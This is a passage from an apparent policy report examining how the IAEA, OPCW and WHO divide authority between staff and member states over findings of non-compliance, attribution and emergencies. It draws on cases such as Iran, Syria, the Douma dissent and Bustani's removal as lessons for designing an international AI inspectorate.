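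The pair also compared a random sample of organisations and found that officials had more freedom in designing them when states needed more expertise. States designed about a third of the organisations alone, and these tended to be forums for discussion. These simple comparisons fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations. Officials' influence over an organisation's design is not evidence that the organisation later performs well or badly.

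The model applies only if opponents of a new organisation cannot block it. This matters for AI because the United States opposes global governance. Johnson and Urpelainen describe a precedent for going ahead without full agreement. After the 1973 oil shock, some members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used its unanimity rule to block a joint energy policy. The rest, led by the United States, founded the International Energy Agency. OECD officials helped design the agency and won their secretary-general the right to nominate its head. If governments asked UN or IAEA officials to help design an AI agency, those officials might seek a similar say in choosing its director-general.

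### Would the results hold for an inspectorate?

Few of the cases in these studies involve security. More than three-quarters of the organisations Lall studied work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. Heldt and colleagues include the IAEA but not the OPCW, which is outside the remit of the UN unit whose reports they used.

An inspectorate's success is also harder to judge from governments' ratings. When the World Food Programme delivers food, donors and recipients can both be pleased. A finding that one country has exceeded a training limit would anger that country and please its rival, however sound the evidence. Lall could average governments' ratings because they broadly agreed, but ratings by the United States and China might show little more than which of them the latest finding had hurt. A better test would be how often later evidence confirmed the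 staff's findings, but none of these studies measures that.

Lall's concern about interference by states probably applies even more to an AI agency, because a great power under investigation has a stronger motive to interfere than a donor who wants an aid project moved. His results also suggest that a treaty clause guaranteeing independence would not be enough to prevent this. He expects technical complexity to help, because governments find it harder to redirect work they do not fully understand. An AI agency's work would be complex, but the states most likely to interfere would also have some of the best experts.

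The two studies conflict over Lall's other source of protection, which is alliances with companies, charities and other international bodies. In his account, partners lobby for the agency and help fund it, which makes it harder for states to control. Heldt and colleagues find that wide access for outsiders, combined with staff control over hiring, goes with slack. Both could be right, since freedom from governments can serve the agency's purpose or somebody else's. Lall says that partners protect an agency only if they share its goals and have substantial resources. Frontier AI companies have the resources, but they would also own many of the data centres under inspection. If an AI agency depended on them for money or staff, it could escape pressure from governments but come under pressure from the companies it inspects.

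The IAEA's profile, with its precise mandate and limited access for outsiders, avoids that problem better. But it is a single case, and its low slack score could mean that the staff followed their instructions well or that they avoided trouble with powerful members. Independence may also come from bodies other than the secretariat, and *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy* (Giesen, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) points to expert committees. In an AI agency, such a committee might set the method for estimating how heavily a data centre's chips had been used, and do so before anyone knew which country the next case would involve.

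## Who decides at the IAEA that a state has broken its nuclear commitments?

In practice, the IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its nuclear commitments, but staff choose which facts reach the board, when, and in what words. The founding texts give both staff and governments a plausible claim to make that decision. By 2015 the IAEA had handled more non-compliance cases than all other multilateral arms-control bodies combined, according to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015). Its staff had reported eight states to the board for violations, and the board had declared six of them non-compliant.

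### What the texts require

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting for and inspecting nuclear material. Two texts govern what happens when a state seems to have broken these obligations: Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1950s Statute, and paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, a 1972 document on which the agency bases its safeguards agreement with each of these members.

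Article XII.C makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance". They "shall report any non-compliance" to the director-general, who must pass the report to the board. The board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

So inspectors "determine" and the board "finds". On one reading, the inspectors' conclusion settles whether the state complied, and the board only handles the consequences. On the other, inspectors make an allegation that the board may accept or reject. The second reading seems more natural, because a board that can find non-compliance can presumably also fail to find it. But Iran has used the first to argue that the board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council in 2006, since the inspectors had never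 concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt (2009) rejects this argument in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* but complains that the agency never officially rebutted it.

Paragraph 19 lets the board act without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify" that all the material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, uses a history of the negotiations to explain why. The negotiators doubted that inspectors would ever find conclusive proof, and wanted the board to be able to act on serious suspicion. To protect states from accusations over trivial matters, they also required the board to weigh how much assurance the inspections had provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. In Carlson's view, refusing to cooperate is a serious enough breach to justify a finding, whatever the state may be hiding.

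Under a similar rule, inspectors at the undeclared data centre would have to establish only that the host had withheld the logs and left them unable to tell whether its chips had averaged 40% of their peak speed. This puts the burden of proof on the host, but it also gives the staff considerable influence, because outsiders can't easily dispute the inspectors' account of what they were able to verify.

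The two texts also differ on what follows a finding. Under the Statute the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, while under paragraph 19 it "may" do so. Findlay takes "may" as a sign of flexibility. Carlson thinks the board must report non-compliance once it has found it, and that "may" only confirms that the board can report a state without definite proof. But Goldschmidt points out that the Statute sets no deadline, so the board can make a finding and then wait to report it. Member states have also never agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

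### How a suspicion reaches the board

An inspector who notices something odd usually raises it first with the people who run the facility. If they can't explain it, the matter goes up through the inspector's superiors to the deputy director-general for safeguards, who decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the director-general. This can involve a lot of judgment. In a North Korean case Findlay describes, the first gap between declared and measured material was only 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. The inspector Olli Heinonen thought the director-general should hear about it anyway, because the North Koreans had been evasive from the start. His colleagues agreed after considerable debate.

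The director-general then has choices that the Statute does not mention. He can call in the state's ambassador, write to its government or visit its capital. He can also brief the board orally, which lets him test whether members would accept a finding before he puts it in writing. Findlay thinks it was never realistic to expect him to act as "a mere post office" and forward the inspectors' report automatically, as the drafters of Article XII.C seem to have imagined.

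### Nine cases

The table lists the board's findings of non-compliance, along with two cases in which staff reported breaches but the board did not find non-compliance. Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining. The last column measures time from the date of the first report to the board, except for Iran in 2025, where it counts from 2019, the year the board gave for the start of Iran's failures.

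| Case | How staff described it | What the board did | Vote | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | "has not been in compliance" | Found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council | 31–1–3 | Days |
| Romania, 1992 | "non-compliance", in an oral report | Chair's statement; reported "for information purposes" | No vote | 1 day |
| North Korea, 1993 | "non-compliance" | Found non-compliance and reported it | 28–2–4 | About 10 months |
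| Libya, 2004 | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Found non-compliance; reported "for information purposes only" | No vote | Under 3 months |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures to report, "of serious concern" | Chair's conclusion; no finding | No vote | About 3 months |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures to report, "a matter of concern" | Chair's conclusion; no finding | No vote | About 6 months |
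| Iran, 2005 | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | Found non-compliance; reported it in 2006 | 22–1–12 | 27 months |
| Syria, 2011 | "very likely" had an undeclared reactor | Found non-compliance and reported it | 17–6–11 | About 2½ years |
| Iran, 2025 | No credible explanation for uranium traces at undeclared sites | Found non-compliance; reported it in 2026 | 19–3–11 | About 6 years |

Support for these findings fell from 31 votes in 1991 to 17 in 2011, which Findlay reads as evidence that the board was becoming more politicised. The trend is real, but Iraq, the 1991 case, is an unusual starting point because it had just lost a war and the Security Council had already ordered it to disarm. Iraq, then a board member, cast the only vote against the finding.

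The Syria vote also shows how much a council's voting rule matters. The board decides these questions by a majority of the members who vote for or against, so abstentions don't count, and 17 votes were enough. If the Statute had required a majority of all 35 members, which is 18, the board would not have made a finding against Syria on the same evidence.

The board acted quickly in the early cases, and agreement among its members explains this better than the staff's use of the word "non-compliance". The board acted on North Korea the day after receiving a written report that contained the word, but it also reached a finding on Libya within three weeks of the staff's February report, even though staff avoided the word in that case. Laura Rockwood, who was one of the agency's legal advisers, told Findlay that board members in the first three cases generally accepted that a violation had occurred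 and that the Security Council should know. In Iran's case, she said, they disagreed strongly.

### How the board waited on Iran

In August 2002, an opposition group revealed that Iran had undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, described "a number of failures" to report material and facilities in his first written report to the board, in June 2003. The United States wanted him to use the word "non-compliance", hoping that the board would then send the case to the Security Council. Other governments wanted him to leave it out.

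ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use the term "non-compliance". They advised that he had discretion, and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. He chose "breaches" for his report of November 2003, later explaining that he did not want to "prejudice the Board". The board then used his wording in its own resolution. He also wrote that there was "no evidence" so far that the undeclared activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. This infuriated the US government, and its ambassador told the board that the agency was dismissing important facts its own inspectors had found.

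The board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, based on failures that staff had reported 22 months earlier. Much of what changed in between was the diplomacy. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and had indicated that the board could deal with the matter itself if Iran kept its word. That arrangement later collapsed. If the decision had been up to staff, they would probably have found Iran non-compliant in 2003. Whether that would have been better depends on whether the negotiations were worth trying, and inspectors have no special ability to judge that.

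### Who should use the word?

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when the Iran case began, argues that the board's treatment of South Korea and Egypt set a dangerous precedent. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in secret laboratory experiments. Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and experiments that ran from 1990 to 2003. Some of Iran's undeclared work also involved small amounts of material, such as the 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride it used to test centrifuges, but the board did not treat that work as trivial.

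Goldschmidt suspects that politics influenced both decisions. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the board had not yet declared Iran's much worse violations non-compliance. But he accepts that there was no sign of military involvement in either country. Carlson is more sympathetic to the board. He blames the failures on poorly trained officials and weak regulators, and thinks a board that has considered all the facts may reasonably conclude that nobody diverted anything.

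Goldschmidt proposes that whenever the director-general sends the board a special report on one state's safeguards problems, it should count as a report of non-compliance unless the director-general explicitly states otherwise in it. The board could still decline to make a formal finding. But staff would no longer have to decide whether to use the politically charged term "non-compliance", and an accused state could no longer exploit the term's absence from a report.

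One objection is that staff might avoid special reports and mention awkward cases only in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which the agency does not publish in full. Goldschmidt replies that staff wouldn't risk their credibility by hiding something that might later turn out to be a weapons programme. He adds that a report needn't hurt a state that cooperates. The board reported Libya "for information purposes only", and the United States began lifting its sanctions the next month.

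His second answer is stronger than his first. He says the agency's published annual reports stopped mentioning Egypt after the board declined to act, although in February 2005 staff had still been checking whether Egypt's declarations were complete. This suggests that staff can stop mentioning a case once governments have shown that they don't want to pursue it, though it doesn't prove that anyone hid anything.

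Findlay draws the opposite lesson from the Iran dispute. He thinks staff should describe the violations precisely and leave the word to the board, because governments should take responsibility for accusing another government and staff need to protect their reputation for neutrality. He also doubts that any definition could settle borderline cases. Australia's delegation argued at the time that avoiding the word was itself a political choice. ElBaradei's reasons lend this some support because, though they may have been good, they were not technical. He feared that Iran would leave the NPT if pressed too hard, as North Korea had just done, and his sympathisers say he wanted to give diplomacy more time.

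The disagreement depends partly on what non-compliance means. Goldschmidt lists acts that clearly qualify, such as failing to declare nuclear material or obstructing inspectors. Staff can check most of these against records and their own experience. Carlson reserves the term for a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement and justify involving the Security Council. Deciding that means judging the state's explanation and likely intentions, which is harder to call technical. An AI treaty could let staff declare that a training run exceeded the limit and that nobody reported it, and leave the council to decide whether this was serious.

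The wording matters even if the lawyers were right that the terms are equivalent. Staff wrote of "breaches" by Libya and Iran, and the board eventually found both non-compliant. It made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt, where staff wrote only of "failures" to report. Staff may have anticipated what the board would accept, or used stronger terms for worse conduct. But the milder word made it easier for governments to be lenient if they wanted to be.

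### The dispute over the state-level concept

Between 2012 and 2014, member states argued about how much judgment staff should use before they reach any finding. The agency had traditionally inspected each type of facility according to fixed criteria, so similar plants in different countries received similar treatment. Under the state-level concept, staff instead assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. They identify the plausible routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb and concentrate their inspections on them. Findlay explains that they can use any relevant information, including satellite images and intelligence from other governments. A team then reaches a single conclusion about each state every year.

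Russia led the objections. It and several developing countries feared that staff would treat states differently on subjective grounds, and that rival governments could steer inspectors by feeding them intelligence. Intelligence from governments had a mixed record. In 1993 US satellite images helped persuade the board that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste, although the North Korean ambassador dismissed them as fakes. A decade later, documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger turned out to be fake.

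In September 2012 the General Conference asked the director-general, Yukiya Amano, to explain the concept to the board. His 2013 report did not satisfy the critics, so he issued a longer one in 2014. He assured members that the concept gave the agency no new rights and states no new obligations, and that staff would base their conclusions on technical considerations. The board took note of the second report without formally approving the concept. Staff didn't need prior approval, so they kept applying it, and the critics could not veto it.

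### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran non-compliant for a second time. OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board finds Iran not complying with obligations* gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The finding followed a report by the current director-general, Rafael Grossi. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month.

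Iran accuses the agency of giving political cover to the attacks. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated the accusation in a letter to board members' governments in June 2026. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, he pointed out that the attacks came less than 24 hours after the 2025 resolution and asked whether the agency was again providing such cover. China and Russia joined Iran in criticising Grossi's recent reports as political.

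Grossi rejected the accusation in television interviews soon after the attacks. He said his report contained little new and that nobody could seriously believe it had caused the war. He also said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he was saying so too late.

The report and the vote more plausibly made the attack easier to justify than caused it, since a military operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. ElBaradei had faced the opposite complaint in 2003, when he volunteered that there was no evidence of a weapons programme and the United States accused the agency of playing down the danger. Grossi's experience also counts against Findlay's view that leaving the verdict to governments protects the staff, because Iran blamed the director-general even though the board made the determination in 2025.

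Inspectors lost most of their access after the attacks. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had withdrawn all of them for their safety by the end of June, and that they had since returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. The agency had estimated that Iran's stockpile held about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In June 2026 staff said they could not provide any information on the stockpile's size or whereabouts, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand answers, but still did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

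The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. Eight days before the vote, staff had reported that they "could not verify the status" of the closed facilities and the nuclear material there.

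That comes close to the situation paragraph 19 describes. China, Russia and Iran nevertheless issued a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran's ambassador added that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". This is a better argument than the legal one, because a state can't be blamed for damage others did to its facilities. But Carlson notes that the standard agreement already covers temporarily unsafe sites. It requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. As of 2022, nobody had used this provision.

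When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association thinks a similar response is unlikely this time, since China and Russia can veto it. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Araghchi and the US envoy, Steve Witkoff, held indirect talks in New York on 21 September. According to the latest available account, from October 2026, diplomacy has stalled and the bombed sites are still closed to inspectors.

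## What happened when OPCW staff were asked to name who used chemical weapons?

Since 2020, OPCW staff have blamed the Syrian air force for six chemical attacks, and member states suspended Syria's voting rights mainly in response to the first three. Weapons that inspectors have found since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 support the staff's earlier suspicion that his government kept a secret arsenal. But two dozen member states voted against letting staff name culprits, and the organisation's treatment of two dissenting inspectors still damages its credibility.

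The IAEA seldom has to work out who is responsible for a violation, because a state normally has to answer for any undeclared uranium on its territory. But in Syria's civil war, proof that somebody had released chlorine in a town did not show which side had done it. An AI agency could have the same problem if it traced a cyberattack to an AI agent but couldn't tell which company or government was running it.

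### From New York to The Hague

The OPCW administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it declared. Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014. The director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, sent a Fact-Finding Mission with Syria's consent, rather than wait for a member to demand a challenge inspection, which three-quarters of the council can block. The mission could report whether somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but it could not name the user.

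In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to answer that second question, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. Its investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed Islamic State for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh. But the team could continue only if the Security Council kept renewing its mandate, and in November 2017 Russia, Assad's main ally, vetoed the renewal.

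Eleven governments, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, then called a special session of the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, and that the British draft passed by 82 to 24 on 27 June 2018. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, counts 26 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against the draft, but so did India, South Africa and the Philippines. So states got around a veto by moving the question to a body where they had pooled more of their authority, and that body delegated to staff the job of naming who had used chemical weapons.

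Member states gave staff the job of naming perpetrators, but within limits. The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, requires staff to identify perpetrators in Syria only in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use and the earlier UN team did not report. Staff send their conclusions to the council and the UN secretary-general. Governments still decide whether a state has broken the Convention and how to respond. The staff formed an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019.

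Outside Syria, the director-general can provide experts to help identify culprits if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for them. The United Kingdom wants the OPCW to go further in Ukraine. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero cites a Ukrainian national report that Russian forces are using riot-control agents in battle, and asks states to support "independent OPCW identification of those responsible".

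### Does the Convention allow it?

Russia complained that the organisation and its investigators had exceeded their mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The legal case for this is that the Convention requires staff to carry out "the verification measures provided for in the Convention", which do not include naming perpetrators. On this view, governments that wanted to add that task should have amended the treaty, and a single vote against can defeat an amendment. Opponents also hold that assigning blame for such attacks is a matter for the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

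Supporters point out that the conference may take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope and has a duty to review compliance. Their most specific argument is that the Convention's Verification Annex requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything they learn that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision echoes this wording in directing staff to identify perpetrators by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

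The annex gives supporters the stronger argument about evidence. A chemist who matches sarin from a crater to a particular government's stockpile has reported its origin, and it would be odd to forbid her to say whose stockpile it was. The annex helps less with identifying who fired the weapon, since armies lose weapons and rebels capture them. Supporters must justify that task under the conference's general power, which could justify giving staff almost any task that two-thirds of voting states favoured. No court has ruled on the question. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by stating whether staff may name the operator of a system or only describe what the system did.

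### Reasonable grounds to believe

The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the accused was responsible. Many international inquiries use this standard, which requires enough reliable and consistent evidence to convince a reasonable person. That is more than suspicion but less than a criminal court needs to convict. The team is not a judicial body (The Algemeiner, *Syrian Air Force Behind Chemical Attacks, Investigation Team Finds*, 2020), and it blacked out the names of individuals in its first report.

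That report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The investigators studied satellite images and casualties' symptoms, consulted experts, and used samples that OPCW staff had already obtained in Syria. They concluded that members of the Syrian air force had used sarin on 24 and 30 March and chlorine on 25 March (OPCW, 2020). The strongest evidence was the sarin's chemical signature, which matched samples that OPCW laboratories had kept from Syria's declared stockpile (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*).

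The investigators also concluded that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces. This inference is plausible given how armies work, but it is weaker evidence than a written order would be.

In later reports, the investigators blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita, and in 2024 they blamed Islamic State for a mustard-gas attack on Marea. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so they could not rely on a distinctive stockpile as they had with the sarin. At Saraqib they checked witnesses' accounts against models of how the gas would have spread.

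The team takes up only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed as real or likely. In a statement that the OPCW (2022) circulated, Syria complained that the mission was unfair because it investigated hastily when somebody accused the government but delayed when the government accused terrorists.

### What governments did with the findings

The council took up the Ltamenah report in July 2020 and condemned Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Condemns Syrian Regime over Sarin Attacks*. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. The report was the first in which staff formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

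Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in either body, as The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) reports. No member had faced such a sanction before, although the newspaper calls it largely symbolic. In November 2023 the conference also agreed on measures to restrict chemical transfers to Syria.

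The council acted three months after receiving the staff's report, while the IAEA's board took 27 months to act on Iran, in 2005. A report that names the perpetrator leaves governments less to argue about. But the attacks on Ltamenah were already three years old, and in 2020 the council had no negotiations comparable to the European talks with Iran to wait for. The sanctions did not make Syria comply. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by Assad's government.

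### Two inspectors dissent over Douma

Dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syria a week later, before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the scene. Its findings would therefore help to show whether the three countries had been right to bomb. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas.

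Two OPCW inspectors objected. One of them, Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. His superiors told him that this was a question of who was responsible, which the mission could not consider, and that he should pass his study to the new attribution team. Their answer fitted the division of labour but was scientifically poor, because how a cylinder arrived is also evidence of whether an attack took place.

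Brendan Whelan had written most of the mission's first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. OPCW managers published a 34-page interim report and kept the rest for further analysis. The OPCW maintains that Whelan agreed to the shorter version in writing. This account comes from al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), whose author is a fierce critic of the dissenters and argues that the final report covered most of the material left out of the interim report. Whelan's draft listed a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation of the deaths but did not rule out a chemical attack.

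The dissenters' best evidence is an opinion that the final report left out. The journalist Aaron Maté, who has long supported the dissenters, reports in *As US and OPCW move on* that German military toxicologists told members of the team in June 2018 that chlorine had not caused the deaths. The omission does not overturn the 2019 report, which did not tie the deaths to a particular chemical. The opinion is a bigger problem for the attribution team's 2023 report, which concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that the chlorine killed 43 people. That team consulted a different toxicologist and found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine, which Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’* acknowledges even as it attacks the OPCW. But the organisation has never publicly explained why it preferred one opinion to the other.

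Henderson's study appeared online in May 2019, and in October Whelan presented his case to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. The OPCW opened an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality, and its investigators interviewed 29 people. They reported in February 2020 that both men had deliberately broken the rules, but found too little evidence to conclude that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study. Fernando Arias, by then the director-general, used the leak inquiry to dismiss their science, telling member states that the pair "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

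Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured him, and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought. They did not rule on what happened in Douma, but Brazil's ambassador raised the missing toxicology at the council in July 2026, saying it "may have had an impact on the robustness of the conclusions". *Latest Communication with the new OPCW Director General* (Robinson, 2026) publishes a September letter whose signatories, campaigners for the dissenters, knew of no reply.

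The dissenters have not shown that anyone staged the attack, but the OPCW made their case look stronger by giving outsiders so little to check. It had good reasons for some secrecy, since witnesses could face reprisals and Dutch authorities had caught Russian agents trying to hack into its wifi in April 2018. Staff could still have summarised the toxicologists' opinion without naming anyone and explained why they gave it little weight. Doing so in 2019 would probably have harmed the organisation much less than seven years of dispute.

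### The removal of José Bustani

One member of the Brussels panel was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the OPCW's first director-general. In 2000 the conference renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term ending in May 2005. In March 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked the council to call for his resignation. The OPCW later defended his removal by citing doubts about his management. Bustani has said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, and inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

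The US motion failed in the council, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the conference, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. These totals come from the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The results differed mainly because a motion in the council needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against, while the conference doesn't count abstentions.

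| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Support among votes cast | Support if abstentions count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March 2002: ask Bustani to resign | 17–5–18 | 77% | 43% | Failed |
| Conference, April 2002: dismiss Bustani | 48–7–43 | 87% | 49% | Passed |
| Conference, June 2018: let staff name perpetrators | 82–24–26 | 77% | 62% | Passed |
| Council, July 2020: condemn Syria | 29–3–9 | 91% | 71% | Passed |
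| Conference, April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87–15–34 | 85% | 64% | Passed |

The conference makes these decisions by a two-thirds majority that excludes abstentions. This rule made it easy for the United States to remove Bustani as director-general, and later let states get around Russia's veto. If abstentions had counted, all three decisions would have failed unless some abstaining states had voted in favour. Bustani would have kept his job, staff would not have gained the power to name perpetrators, and Syria would have kept its vote.

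Bustani took his case to the ILO tribunal. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that the judges could not review, and that a director-general was not a member of staff. In 2003 the judges rejected both arguments, set the dismissal aside and awarded him damages. They reasoned that a fixed term protects a director-general's independence, and that he would be exposed to political pressure if states could end it at will. By then his successor had been in office for a year, and Bustani had asked for compensation rather than his job. The ruling makes a dismissal more expensive, but a future director-general who offends a major funder will still know that the United States had Bustani removed within five weeks.

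### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Syria's new government has let OPCW staff interview witnesses and enter sites previously closed to them, and has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and by May 2026 the OPCW had heard of more than 100 others. That month inspectors confirmed that dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets had been found. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Al Jazeera's *بعد 13 عاما.. "السارين" يفتح من جديد ملف جرائم نظام الأسد الكيميائية*.

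In August staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had done so for declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November they found what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

These discoveries strongly support the staff's long refusal to certify Syria's declaration as complete, but they are weaker evidence about particular attacks. A hidden sarin rocket shows that Assad's government had the means to use sarin and lied about it, but not who released chlorine in Douma. The attribution team's January 2026 report on Kafr Zeita is a somewhat better test of its attributions, because Syria cooperated with the team for the first time, as Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reports. The team again blamed Assad's air force, this time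 for a 2016 chlorine attack that injured 35 people whom it could name. But Syria's new rulers fought Assad and have a strong motive to confirm his guilt, so documents from his own officials would be more convincing than the new government's cooperation.

Governments also took back a decision they had tied to a staff finding. Under the 2021 suspension, Syria would regain its rights only after the director-general reported that it had completed every required step. In November 2025 the conference let the council decide instead, "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW.

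That was a reasonable choice, since the government on which states had imposed the condition no longer existed. But the condition was written to depend on staff's judgment, and it lasted only as long as governments wanted it to.

The staff may not be able to finish the search. In October 2026 the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the OPCW was running out of money because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, she said it might have to cut core activities, including missions to Syria, unless the situation improved soon. The United States co-sponsored the 2018 decision that gave staff the power to name perpetrators. Opponents failed to vote that decision down, but late payments by countries that supported it could now limit the staff's work.

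## What happens when a director-general can decide alone?

The WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency without a vote by member states. In May 2026 he did so two days after a laboratory identified the disease, but four earlier decisions under the same rule took between one month and nearly a year. An official with sole authority can act quickly but may still hesitate for fear of how governments will react, or because advisers disagree.

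### How staff acquired the power

In November 2002, people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with SARS, a new respiratory disease. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on diseases that cross borders, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO staff depended on governments to report outbreaks, and China told them very little until February 2003.

The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, acted without waiting for clearer authority. In March the WHO issued a global alert, and over the next few weeks it advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong, Guangdong, Beijing and Toronto. Brundtland also publicly criticised China's secrecy. Canada protested that the advice about Toronto was unjustified, and the WHO withdrew it within a week.

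Although WHO staff had exceeded their mandate and damaged members' tourism, this was not a clear case of agency slack, because most governments decided that they wanted a WHO that could act this way. In 2005 they adopted new Regulations, which cover dangerous events whatever their cause and let staff use unofficial reports. The Regulations also let the director-general determine whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

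### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12 of the Regulations, a director-general who thinks there is an emergency must consult the country where it is happening. If that country's government agrees, the director-general asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what measures to recommend. If the government and the director-general can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. But "the DG shall make the final determination", in the wording that PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, reproduces. A government that disagrees can therefore add a step to the process but can't veto the result.

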